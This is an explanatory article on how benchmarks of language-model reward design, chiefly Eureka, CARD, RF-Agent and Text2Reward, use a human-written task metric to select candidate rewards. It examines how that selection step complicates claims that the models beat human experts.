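# Ground-truth selection in benchmarks of language-model reward design

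## Rewards, task metrics and the search for a good reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The code that produces the score at each step is the reward function. Good reward functions are difficult to write, and since about 2023 many researchers have used large language models to write them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eureka* that rewards written by GPT-4 beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, and other groups have made similar claims since.

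In many of these studies, the language model wrote dozens of candidate rewards, and the researchers kept the one whose trained agent scored best on a human-written measure of success. This step is called ground-truth selection. The researchers usually compared the selected reward with a single fixed reward from an expert.

### Agent, policy and reward

In one task, a simulated robot arm with a gripper stands in front of a closed cabinet. Ma and colleagues gave the language model the task description "To open the cabinet door". At each time step, the agent receives 23 numbers that describe the arm and the door, and outputs 9 numbers that drive the arm's joints and fingers. The simulator then advances one step, and the reward function computes a single number from the new state.

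The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. At the start of training it is close to random. The learning algorithm runs the policy through many attempts and gradually shifts it towards the actions that brought more total reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) pointed out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory and the algorithms do not depend on where the rewards come from. If the reward function gives reward for waving at the cabinet, training will produce an arm that waves at the cabinet.

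### Why a success test is not enough

The cabinet task already has a test for success, which returns 1 if the position of the door exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. ("Door" may be imprecise, since Ma and colleagues list a reward term called "drawer extention" for this environment.) The obvious plan is to use this test as the reward.

A random policy almost never passes the success test for opening a cabinet, because it has to reach the handle, close the fingers on it and pull, all by accident. An attempt that ends two centimetres from the handle scores 0, and so does one that swings the arm away from the cabinet. If a thousand attempts all score 0, the algorithm has no basis for ranking them. A reward like this is called sparse. Success flags in robotics are a standard example of a signal that matches the designer's intent well but is hard to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward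 Design* (2026), a comparison of reward-design methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes this trade-off.

People therefore write dense rewards, which pay for partial progress. For the cabinet, one might write (the weights here are invented):

reward = 1 × (closeness of hand to handle, from 0 to 1) + 1 × (1 if the fingers hold the handle) + 4 × (fraction of the way the door has opened)

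A near miss now scores higher than a wild swing, so the algorithm can learn from its first attempts. Adding such terms is called reward shaping.

The weights, however, are guesses. Under this formula, an arm that grips the handle and never pulls collects 2 points at every step. If pulling often makes the fingers slip, the arm may learn to hold still, which earns a high total reward but scores 0 on the success test. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a class of shaping terms that leaves the best policy unchanged, but a hand-written sum like the one above has no such guarantee. So designers try a reward, watch what the arm does and adjust the reward. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92 percent of the reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners polled said they designed rewards by manual trial and error.

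A benchmark environment such as the cabinet usually comes with two pieces of human-written code that are easy to confuse. The reference reward is the dense reward used to train the agent, and it serves as the "human expert" in most comparisons with language models. The task metric, written F, is used to grade the trained policy. For the cabinet, F is the success test averaged over many attempts; for a running robot, it might be the distance covered.

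### The reward design problem

Singh and colleagues formalized the relation between rewards and task metrics. They were studying evolution and animal motivation, where an animal feels hunger and curiosity while natural selection acts on how well it reproduces. They therefore distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which someone else judges the agent, and asked which reward leads to the most fitness.

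Recent papers on language models use a restatement by Ma and colleagues. It has four parts:

- M, a model of the world: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which actions change states.
- 𝓡, the space of reward functions under consideration.
- A, a learning procedure that takes a reward R and returns a policy trained on it in M.
- F, the task metric, which takes a policy and returns a score.

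The problem is to find the reward whose trained policy scores highest:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(A(R))\right]$$

The formula describes choosing a reward R, training a policy on it, and grading that policy with F. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes an expectation sign, which Ma and colleagues leave out, because two training runs on the same reward can end differently. F grades only the policy, so the points that the arm collected under R don't affect the policy's grade. Finding out how good R is requires training a policy on it and testing the result, so each query takes a lot of computation.

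The one difference in the 2009 version is that F measured the agent's performance over its whole lifetime, including early mistakes, averaged over a range of environments. A reward that only sped up learning therefore scored higher, whereas in the newer version it does so only if the policy is better when training stops.

The formula does not require R to resemble F, and the first experiments showed how much the two can differ. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. F counted only successful eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning different values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let agents learn under each for 75,000 steps. A reward that was positive for eating and zero for everything else did very poorly. The best reward gave a hungry agent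 −0.05 per step when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not, so the agent learned to go and drink. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Rewards that made drinking too attractive produced agents that were rarely thirsty but did not eat enough.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether the agent's reward, R, should match the designer's goal, F. They argued that often it should not, because real agents have limited foresight, memory and perception, and a different reward can make up for these limits. One of their agents was a simulated bird that hunted worms in three corridors and could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. When its reward was the designer's goal, the number of worms eaten, the bird ate fewer than 0.00001 worms per step, compared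 with 0.006 for a bird that moved at random. The best reward they found put most of its weight on actions the bird had not taken recently in that spot and a small weight on eating. With that reward, the bird ate about 0.075 worms per step. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worms but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward improved on the designer's goal.

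Singh, Lewis and colleagues noted in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that if the space of rewards includes one that equals F, the optimal reward can never do worse on F than that one. The same argument holds for any other reward in the space, so if the expert's reward is included, the optimal reward does at least as well as the expert's, whoever or whatever proposed the candidates. Real searches have no such guarantee, because they cover a tiny part of the space and measure F with noise, but the definition of an optimal reward still favours whichever side gets to search.

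The formula also doesn't specify where F comes from. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) poses the same maximisation and allows either a human operator to provide F or a program to determine it automatically. In the benchmark comparisons discussed here, people had written F before the search began.

### The search loop

Almost every automated method approaches the problem with the same cycle, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks into stages. For the cabinet task, the cycle runs as follows.

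1. Propose. A language model reads the task description and some information about the environment, often its source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The reference reward stays hidden from it.
2. Check. The system discards programs that crash. Some methods also try to screen out weak candidates here, before spending computation on them.
3. Train. The learning algorithm trains at least one policy on each surviving candidate, from scratch or from an earlier policy.
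4. Evaluate. Something grades each policy. It may be F, or it may be a judge, meaning a person or a model that looks at the arm's behaviour and rates it.
5. Select. The system keeps the best candidate, or a handful of good ones.
6. Revise. The model receives the survivors with feedback on how training went, and writes the next batch.

Training takes the most compute, so researchers describe the search budget by the number of candidates and the amount of training each one gets. For example, five rounds of eight candidates, each trained for a million simulation steps, produce 40 trained policies and use 40 million steps in total.

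Candidate rewards from a single batch can differ greatly in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of the Eureka method on a task where a robot must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards from the same prompt, and all eight passed the check. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. The best reward was not known until Eureka scored the policies with the task metric. Eureka then gave that reward back to the language model to improve.

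Human designers go through the same cycle by hand, which practitioners jokingly call "graduate student descent". However, a published benchmark contains only the final reward from the human search.

### Reward search before language models

Proposing and selecting rewards does not require a language model. Singh and colleagues did both by brute force, testing 3,240 rewards in the food-and-water grid and 54,000 in a second experiment. For each reward, they tried several settings of the learning algorithm and kept the best score. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced brute force with genetic programming, which creates new programs by varying the ones that score well. On the same grid, his evolved rewards beat the best one from the exhaustive search, and his search slowed only a little when he added irrelevant variables. Niekum, Barto and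 Spector published the approach in a journal article, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, also in 2010. AutoRL, from 2019, tuned the settings of predefined reward components on a larger scale.

Ma and colleagues describe these earlier searches as confined to parameters inside ready-made reward templates. That description fits AutoRL but not Niekum's system, which could in principle write any computable function. Like the recent work, the earlier searches all optimised a metric that people had supplied. Language models changed the first stage of the loop, because their knowledge of programming and the physical world yields far better guesses than random variation.

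It is hard to tell from a headline result how much better a model's rewards are than an expert's. Suppose a model writes 40 rewards for the cabinet and F is used to pick one. The arm trained on that reward opens the door in 90 percent of attempts, against 70 percent for an arm trained on the expert's reference reward. The model's typical reward may be better than the expert's, or it may be worse, with so much variation that one of the 40 happened to be good. The published number would be the same in either case. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) listed Eureka's reliance on access to a fitness function to decide which reward is best as one of the method's limitations.

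The second case would still be a useful result, since a search that turns a success test into a working dense reward saves people a lot of labour. But it would support the narrower claim that a model, with F to sort its attempts, can write a good training signal for a goal that people have already made measurable. It would be little evidence of how well the model writes rewards unaided, and no evidence of whether a model could set the goal itself. When a model's reward beats the expert's, it is therefore unclear how much of the improvement is due to the model that wrote the reward and how much to the metric that the researchers used to choose it.

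## Tracing the task metric through the Eureka study

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka in enough detail to trace the task metric, F, from the first batch of candidates to the headline result. Nine of the 29 tasks come from Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 come from the Dexterity benchmark, in which two robot hands work together to throw and catch objects, open doors or pour from a kettle. The human baseline was each benchmark's reference reward.

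The researchers report in the abstract that Eureka beat experts on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. In their list of contributions, they write that Eureka "autonomously generates rewards that outperform expert human rewards".

The 83 percent win rate appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matches or exceeds the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. Together these make up 24 of 29 tasks, or 83 percent, so the share on which Eureka did strictly better may be lower.

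### What F measures

The benchmark supplies a separate F for each task, and most fit on one line. Below, 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

- Opening a cabinet: 1[cabinet_pos > 0.39]
- Making a humanoid run: cur_dist - prev_dist, the ground covered since the previous step
- Turning an object in a robot hand: the number of consecutive successes, where a success means rot_dist < 0.1
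- Throwing an object from one hand to the other: 1[dist < 0.03]

The Dexterity metrics are all threshold tests like the last one, although one gives half credit when only one of two blocks is in place. On six of the nine Isaac Gym tasks, F is a graded quantity such as speed, distance from a target or time before falling.

An automatic script cuts the environment's source code down to the part that computes the agent's observations, so GPT-4 doesn't see the code for the task metric F or the reference reward.

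The task descriptions given to GPT-4 are sometimes poor, and in those cases F contains information about the goal that the text lacks. The description of DoorCloseInward asks for "a closed door to be opened", but a policy passes on F when door_handle_dist is below 0.5, which presumably means that the door is shut. GPT-4 cannot tell from the description which way the door should move. However, a candidate that moves it the wrong way will score near zero, so the search will drop it.

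### One search, step by step

Eureka runs the search loop with 16 candidates per round and uses F to grade and select them. Some candidates crashed, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran. The pseudocode lists F as a required input, along with the task description and the language model.

GPT-4 receives each round's winner and a text summary of its training run, which the researchers call reward reflection. The summary lists the values of each reward term and of F at ten points during training, along with the highest, average and lowest values that F reached.

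In one published example, the task is to turn an object in a robot hand. The best reward of the first round had a single term, which increased as the object approached the target orientation. In the summary, F rose from 0.00 to 8.83, with a peak of 9.29. GPT-4 cited the rising success rate as a sign that the agent was learning, and proposed a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The new reward scored 10.43.

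The new code does not match GPT-4's explanation of it. For any spin speed above 5, the penalty is

$$\exp(-10 \times (\text{speed} - 5))$$

At a speed of 5.1 this comes to 0.37, but at a speed of 6 it is about 0.00005. The penalty therefore applies just above 5 and nearly vanishes at the high speeds it was meant to discourage. Selection by F does not depend on whether the reasoning behind a reward is sound. Because each of these two rewards had only one training run, the higher score could also come from a lucky run rather than a better reward. A person reading the code might have rejected the penalty as a bug, but Eureka kept it because the reward containing it scored higher.

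GPT-4's instructions for reading the summary also depend on F. They are to rewrite the entire reward if the success rate stays near zero, and to adjust individual terms if their values hardly change during training.

To measure how much the summary contributes, the researchers removed the values of the reward terms and left only the values of F. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 percent, so the detail about individual terms helped GPT-4 beyond what F provided. The study has no experiment that keeps the terms and removes F, so the result does not show how well GPT-4 would revise its rewards without seeing the task metric.

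A search runs for five rounds. GPT-4 works from the best reward of the latest round, even when an earlier round produced a better one, because Eureka deletes older rewards from the conversation to save space. Eureka also records the highest-scoring reward from any round and returns it at the end of the search, so a bad final round can't lower the result.

### The best of five searches

The researchers ran the search five times from scratch on each task, which they call a standard way of finding better maxima in global optimisation. Each search had five rounds of 16 candidates, making 400 candidates per task, minus those that crashed. The expert supplied one reward per task. The comparison also included Language to Rewards, an automated method in which a language model fills in templates, with 80 candidates per task.

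In an appendix, Ma and colleagues write that they averaged over the five searches in the experiment that removed the reward terms from the summary, but used the maximum in all other experiments. They chose the average because it reveals more about how the language model's behaviour changes. The same reasoning applies to the comparison with human experts, if the question is how well GPT-4 usually designs rewards. The maximum instead measures how good a reward someone can obtain by running the search five times and using F to choose.

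The description of the method doesn't specify which score the researchers used to pick the best search. They may have compared the scores from the searches themselves and retrained only the winner, in which case the final result comes from fresh training runs. Or they may have retrained the winner of each of the five searches and reported the highest retrained score, which would tend to be too high because it is a maximum.

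Suppose five rewards are equally good, with a true success rate of 70 percent, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. Picking one by its search score and then testing it again would give about 70 percent on average. Reporting the best of five final tests would give about 76. More precise measurements would shrink this gap, but a reader can't tell from the published description whether it exists.

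The table lists every point at which F affects the result, and whether the human reward received the same treatment in the study.

| Stage | What F does | Same for the human reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Each round | Picks the best of up to 16 candidates | No |
| Between rounds | Supplies scores for the text feedback to GPT-4 | No |
| End of a search | Picks the best reward from five rounds | No |
| Across searches | Picks the best of five searches | No |
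| Final test | Grades the policies trained on the chosen reward | Yes |

If F appeared only in the last row, it would be an ordinary test of both Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones. But in the other four rows, Eureka also uses F to develop the rewards being tested. Human designers may well have used F or something like it while writing the reference rewards, but the study contains no record of their attempts.

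### How the scores become 52 percent

During the search, each candidate reward gets one training run. The final Eureka reward gets five new runs, as do the human reward and the other baselines. All these runs use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a learning algorithm, with settings the benchmark designers had tuned for the human rewards.

Retraining the final reward in five new runs is an important safeguard because it will usually reveal whether a candidate won a round only because its single run went unusually well. It does not remove the advantage of choosing from up to 400 candidates, since a reward that is better than the rest will still be better when retested.

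In each final run, the researchers take ten snapshots of the policy at fixed intervals, compute F for each and keep the highest value. They then average these maxima over the five runs. A policy that learns to open the cabinet and later loses the ability is still scored on its best snapshot. This raises the scores, but the same rule applies to every method. An earlier version of the paper does not give the number of snapshots, and the later one states that the number was equal for all methods.

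The metrics have different units, so a humanoid's speed can't be averaged with a quadcopter's distance from its target. The researchers therefore convert each result into a human-normalised score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

"Method", "Human" and "Sparse" are the F scores of policies trained on Eureka's reward, the expert's reward and F itself, respectively. If Sparse is 20 percent success, Human 60 percent and Method 80 percent, then Eureka's normalised score is (80 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 1.5. When Human is higher than Sparse, a score of 1 means that Eureka's reward does as well as the expert's, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than training on F.

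The formula becomes unstable when Human and Sparse are close together, because the denominator is then near zero. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet task has a normalised score of 11.98, which does not mean that its policy was twelve times as good as the human one. F for this task is a success rate, so the numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator must be 0.083 or less. The expert's shaped reward and the bare success test therefore produced policies whose success rates were within about 8 percentage points of each other.

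To limit the effect of such outliers, the researchers clip each task's score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks. The 52 percent presumably corresponds to an average clipped score of 1.52. Without the upper limit, the cabinet task's score of 11.98 would alone have accounted for 38 percentage points of the average improvement. The lower limit favours Eureka, because a reward that does much worse than Sparse counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

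Even with clipping, the average is weak evidence of how Eureka performs on a typical task. A task at the upper limit adds about 7 percentage points. If Eureka had hit the limit on seven or eight tasks and exactly matched the experts on all the others, the average improvement would still be about 52 percent. The average therefore doesn't show that Eureka's policies are generally about 50 percent better than those trained on human rewards.

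### What readers are told about F

Ma and colleagues are open about the role of F. They define the goal of reward design as finding a shaped reward for a "ground-truth reward function" that may be difficult to optimise directly, and state that the designer can query this function. The pseudocode uses F to choose the winner of each round. Later, they write that they optimised the rewards in their main experiments against a fixed task metric. They add that such a metric may not fully match what people want, and may not exist for many open-ended tasks.

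The Eureka abstract describes GPT-4 as performing "evolutionary optimization over reward code" without mentioning what is being optimised. It also stresses that Eureka needs no task-specific prompting, which is true of the initial instructions. Those are the same for every task apart from the description and the environment code. But the benchmarks supplied a separate metric F for each of the 29 tasks, and every later prompt includes its values.

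Eureka's search is "autonomous" in the sense that it needs no human help once it begins. Many readers will take the word to cover the judging of the results as well, but that judging relies on definitions of success that the benchmark designers wrote earlier for each task.

Ma and colleagues posted the Eureka paper on 19 October 2023 and revised it on 30 April 2024. They originally described reward reflection as tracking the components of the reward during training. The revision clarifies that it also tracks the task metric.

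Their publicity is less informative than either version. On the project website, Ma and colleagues claim "super human-level reward functions" and explain that fast simulation lets Eureka evaluate large batches of candidates, but they don't mention what standard it uses to evaluate them. NVIDIA, where several of the researchers worked, announced that Eureka "autonomously writes reward algorithms to train bots" and outperforms experts on more than 80 percent of tasks. The announcement describes how Eureka summarises the training results and prompts the language model for better rewards, and concludes that "the AI is self-improving".

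A human-written test identifies which of GPT-4's attempts at a reward worked, and the model's later attempts benefit from that information. GPT-4 itself does not change during the search. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably think that GPT-4 judged its own rewards.

### The chicken-and-egg objection

If Eureka needs F, it may seem to assume away the hard part of the problem. *REvolve* calls this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in its introduction, because anyone able to design a good fitness measure could arguably design an effective reward just as easily. A table in the slides for *REvolve* marks a fitness function as required for Eureka but not for a human expert.

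A success test that is too sparse to train on can still work well for selecting policies, because it only has to rank policies that have already been trained on dense rewards.

Ranking candidates by F is easier than training on F only if the language model can write candidates that produce at least partly successful policies. Suppose that each of GPT-4's candidates has a 10 percent chance of producing a policy that sometimes succeeds. The chance that all 16 candidates in the first round fail is then 0.9^16, or about 19 percent. In the other 81 percent of cases, F can identify a candidate for GPT-4 to improve. If the chance per candidate were 0.1 percent, all 16 scores would usually be zero, and F would be as useless for selection as it is for training.

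The Sparse baseline tests the reply, because it uses F directly as the reward. Ma and colleagues find that Eureka outperforms all the baselines, including Sparse, over the 20 Dexterity tasks combined. If writing F were as good as writing a reward, Sparse should have done about as well as Eureka. The paper shows the success rates for Sparse only in charts, but the normalised scores also provide some evidence, since any score above 0 means that a reward beat direct training on F. The cabinet reward scored 11.98, and one of the rewards for turning an object in the hand scored 1.45.

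The comparison is uneven because Eureka had up to 400 candidates per task, while Sparse was a single reward. It shows that F combined with GPT-4 and a large search beats F alone, which is enough to establish that F is not already a good training reward on these tasks. However, the objection in *REvolve* is about what else a person who can write F could write, and nobody in this dispute proposes training on F as it stands.

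The human rewards are a better test of that point, because experts wrote them for tasks that already had a simple success test. On the kettle task, F checks whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. The much more complicated human reward penalises the distance of all ten fingertips from the two handles and, once both hands are close enough, adds a bonus that grows as the spout nears the bucket. Policies trained on this reward succeeded only 11 percent of the time.

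One possible reason is that the agent seldom reached the part of the reward that concerned pouring. The bonus requires each hand's summed fingertip distance to be below 0.7, but the left hand's averaged 0.88 in the training record. When the researchers gave Eureka this reward as a starting point, the best revision from the first round reached 91 percent. They picked this example to illustrate the method, so it may be unusually favourable, and the winner was again selected using F. Even so, it is a clear case in which people could define success in one line but could not write an effective reward "just as easily".

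The objection is stronger when F is graded. For the running humanoid, F is the ground covered at each step, which an agent can learn from without waiting for a rare success. Even for the cabinet, the person who wrote F had already identified the most important variable. Eureka's reward with the score of 11.98 has three terms. Two of them pay at most 1 each for bringing the gripper to the handle and closing the fingers around it. The third is

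$$\exp(20 \times \text{drawer opening})$$

It equals 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 when the opening reaches 0.39, the threshold in F. An arm that grips the handle but never pulls therefore misses nearly all of the available reward. Much of the design consists of taking the quantity that F tests and making the reward rise very steeply with it. An expert who knew F could have thought of that, although the 11.98 also implies that the expert's actual reward performed about the same as F alone.

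Like the reply on Eureka's behalf, *REvolve* relies on good behaviour being easier to judge than to specify. Its human evaluators watch pairs of 30-to-40-second video clips and choose the one that shows better behaviour. A rating system like the one used in chess turns their choices into fitness scores. The method makes sense only if people can recognise good driving without being able to write a reward for it.

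The remaining disagreement is about whether people can put their judgement into code. They can write a test for whether a drawer has opened past 0.39, though the Sparse and human baselines suggest that turning such a test into a good reward still takes substantial work. The standard for good driving is partly a matter of taste and habit, so writing the metric F for it may be as hard as writing the reward. Eureka's automatic search can't start on such a task until someone has written F.

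## Finding the task metric in other published methods

Ma and colleagues list the task metric, F, as an input in Eureka's pseudocode, so a careful reader will find it. Other studies use the metric in places that are easier to miss, such as a stopping rule, a screening step or the wording of the task. A search that uses F in any of these ways still depends on it, even if it doesn't rank candidates by F.

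### Six questions for any study

These questions locate most uses of F:

1. What ranks the candidate rewards, and what decides which of them to train?
2. What do the instructions and the feedback tell the model about success?
3. What picks the snapshot of the policy that goes into the final test?
4. What stops a training run, or the search itself?
5. What picks the run that the researchers report?
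6. What results did the researchers watch while they developed the method?

A paper's description of the search usually answers the first question. The others often take some digging in the appendices.

The second question covers more than scores. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that the user who describes a task and the expert who writes its success test may not mean the same thing. They therefore have one language model read the description and the success code, then rewrite the description. A second model, which writes the rewards, never sees the success code, but information from F still reaches it through the rewritten description. This could matter a lot for a task like Eureka's DoorCloseInward, where the description and the success test apparently disagree.

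Their system also keeps a running table of the quantities a reward can use, such as positions and speeds. It divides each reward's success rate evenly among the quantities in that reward, so a reward with 60 percent success and three quantities adds 20 points to each. The model receives this table in later rounds.

Eureka's final test uses F to pick the best of ten snapshots. Researchers can avoid selecting with F by grading the last snapshot, or the one that scored highest under the candidate's own reward.

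Stopping rules can bring the task metric F into methods that otherwise don't use it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which analyzes how rewards change during a search, used F to stop policy training early in all four methods it examined. Two of the four were designed to be metric-free, meaning that their search uses neither F nor the reference reward. The paper acknowledges that the stopping rule affects which reward each round keeps.

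Choosing which run to report is sometimes a second search on top of the first, as with Eureka's best of five. DrEureka, which extends Eureka from simulation to physical robots, trains policies under several simulated physics settings and then compares them on the real robot. If a study reports only the best result from such a comparison, it has used the final test to select a policy as well as to evaluate it.

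The sixth question is the hardest to answer, because papers mostly describe the finished method. Heng and colleagues do disclose how they set one threshold. Their system revises a reward differently depending on whether its success rate exceeds the threshold, which they set for each task to the average success rate of 16 rewards drawn beforehand. A search that doesn't use the metric can also have been developed with it, if its designers kept whichever version scored best on F.

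Someone with a new task and no success test would have to replace every one of these uses of F, and the published results don't show how well the method would work afterwards. This includes any stopping rule based on F, which can look like a minor detail on a benchmark, where F already exists and is easy to check. Using F in these ways can also bias the comparison with experts, as in the Eureka study.

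Some uses of the task metric matter much more than others. Using it to pick one reward out of 80 on every task can improve results far more than using it to choose between two and three rounds of revision once for all tasks.

### Eight methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* classifies published methods by what they use to rank candidates and what they give the model as feedback. It calls a method "supervised" if its search uses the task metric for either purpose, and "unsupervised" otherwise.

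Three methods in the table below illustrate different answers to the first question. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a reward directly from a task description and a hand-made summary of the environment. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, which adds automatic feedback from training. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the search as a tree.

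| Method | What ranks the candidates | Is F in the feedback to the model? | Candidates in one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | Nothing | No | One, plus revisions that a person requests |
| Text2Reward | Nothing | No (one version uses a person's comments) | Not stated for the main comparison |
| CARD | Nothing | Yes | 3 |
| DrEureka | Task metric | Yes | Batches, as in Eureka |
| ROSKA | Task metric | Yes | No fixed number |
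| R* | Task metric | Yes | 80 |
| RF-Agent | Task metric | Yes | 88 |
| LaRes | Task metric | Yes | A population, rewritten periodically |

The five methods that rank by F differ mainly in how they use their training runs. ROSKA starts each new policy from a blend of the best earlier policy and a random one. It also keeps drawing rewards until one beats the current best, so the number of candidates depends on F. LaRes trains one agent per reward, in parallel. From time to time, the language model rewrites the less successful rewards and their agents restart from the best agent, so selection happens during training.

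R* produces a quarter of each batch by recombining parts of earlier rewards without calling the language model. It also has the model write small "critic" programs that compare stretches of behaviour, and adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit those comparisons. This adjustment needs no task metric, but R* still uses F to select the best reward.

Language to Rewards is different because it trains no policy. The model sets the weights of ready-made reward terms, a planner uses the resulting reward to choose the robot's movements, and a person types corrections. When other researchers use it as a baseline, as they often do, the ready-made terms can come from the human reward. Sun and colleagues built the terms from components of the expert reward, so they expected the baseline to perform about as well as that reward. Heng and colleagues also used components of the human rewards. A method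 that outperforms this version of Language to Rewards is therefore outperforming a reward that people partly wrote.

The human baseline for both Text2Reward and CARD is again a single reference reward per task.

### RF-Agent: a new search with the same ranking signal

Gao and colleagues argue that earlier search methods make poor use of their own history. Eureka builds only on the best reward from its latest round, so it can get stuck on a mediocre design. RF-Agent keeps every reward in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions, so it can return to an older reward that still looks promising.

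To decide where to continue, the system starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of this formula, until it reaches the end of a branch:

$$\text{UCT} = \frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + \sigma(v)\right)$$

Q reflects the F scores of a reward and its descendants. N counts how often the search has visited that reward, so the square-root term favours less-visited branches. For the last term, a language model reads the reward code and rates how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The weight λ shrinks steadily during the search.

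In an example with invented numbers, reward A has a Q of 0.6 after four visits and reward B has a Q of 0.2 after one. Their parent has five visits, Q ranges from 0 to 0.8, and the model's rating contributes 0.5 for each. With λ at 1, B scores higher, 2.64 to 2.20, because the search has hardly explored it. With λ at 0.1, A scores higher, 0.89 to 0.49. By the end of the search, the choice between rewards depends almost entirely on F.

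Gao and colleagues added the model's rating because the first rewards on a difficult task often score close to zero, so F cannot rank them. The rating does not depend on the metric, so it can still guide the search at this stage. It adjusts the order in which the search explores, but is not used to choose the reward the search finally returns.

Once the system has chosen a reward to build on, it prompts the language model for new ones in five ways. The model can change the reward's structure, change its weights, combine it with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree, reason about the series of revisions that led to it, or write a deliberately different reward. The high-scoring rewards come from an "elite set" selected by F, and those with better scores are more likely to appear in the prompt. The feedback the model receives on each training run also includes F.

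Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks from the two benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, and report that it outperformed earlier language-model methods. RF-Agent and Eureka both use F to choose their rewards, so if RF-Agent beats Eureka with an equal search budget, that is reasonable evidence that its tree search is better. A comparison between RF-Agent and an expert's single reward would have the same imbalance as Eureka's comparison with expert rewards.

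### CARD: no ranking, but a screen based on success

CARD works on one reward at a time. The language model writes a reward, a policy trains on it, and an automatic evaluator turns the results into text for the next revision. Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid Eureka's large, resource-intensive batches, and CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 660,000 for Eureka.

The evaluator's reports include the success rate at intervals during training. They also give details of the attempts with the highest and lowest total reward, including whether each succeeded. The instructions to the model repeat Eureka's advice on how to respond to low success rates.

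Before training on a revised reward, CARD checks it against stored attempts from earlier policies. The success test has already sorted these attempts into successes (τ⁺) and failures (τ⁻). Ideally, the new reward r would give every success a higher average per step than any failure:

$$\min_{\tau^+} \frac{1}{|\tau^+|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau^-} \frac{1}{|\tau^-|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

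Here |τ| is the length of an attempt, and γ is a discount that gives later steps slightly less weight. The average matters because an attempt often ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so a long failure could otherwise collect more reward than a quick success. CARD accepts a reward if it gets the order right often enough, with a threshold of 0.8. Otherwise, it skips the training run and shows the model an example of the problem.

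In one cube-lifting example, a successful attempt received an average reward of −1.64 per step and a failed one −0.17. In response, the model raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10 and halved the penalties for distance and large movements.

Sun and colleagues say this check needs no "ground-truth reward". That is true if the phrase means a graded score to compare candidates with, but the check still needs F to label the attempts. Some of the stored attempts must also have succeeded, because otherwise there are no pairs to compare.

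Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a reward is good for training. The success test alone would pass perfectly despite being sparse, because it rewards every success and no failures. The check may even lead the model to copy the success test. On a door-unlocking task, the model responded to a failed check by adding a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal position, and the success rate then rose sharply.

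According to its pseudocode, CARD returns the last revision of the reward, not the best one it has found. This revision has gone through neither the check nor a training run. With the two revisions used in the main experiments, the search trains at most two policies before the final test. The result therefore does not benefit from best-of-n selection within the search, although F has informed every revision.

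Under these conditions, CARD did at least as well as the expert reward on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, and better on three of those. This is better evidence about the model's typical output than a best-of-400 result, but it applies to a model that receives success rates as feedback.

Sun and colleagues may also have used F to choose the number of revisions. They compared one, two and three revisions on the same tasks and found that two gave the best or comparable results on seven of nine. A third revision helped on some difficult tasks but considerably lowered performance on two others. They do not say whether they chose two revisions before or after seeing these results.

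### Text2Reward: the nearest to an unselected comparison

In the zero-shot version of Text2Reward, the prompt contains the task, a summary of the environment written as Python classes, and general advice, such as to reward a short distance between gripper and object. It includes no example rewards or training results. If the model's reward code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again until the code runs. This repair step selects for working code regardless of how good the resulting policy is.

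Xie and colleagues tested the method on 17 robot-arm tasks, ten from the Meta-World benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2. On ManiSkill2, they also tested a few-shot version, whose prompt includes an expert's reward for a similar task. They tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work best with the expert rewards and kept the same settings for the generated rewards, which if anything favours the expert rewards.

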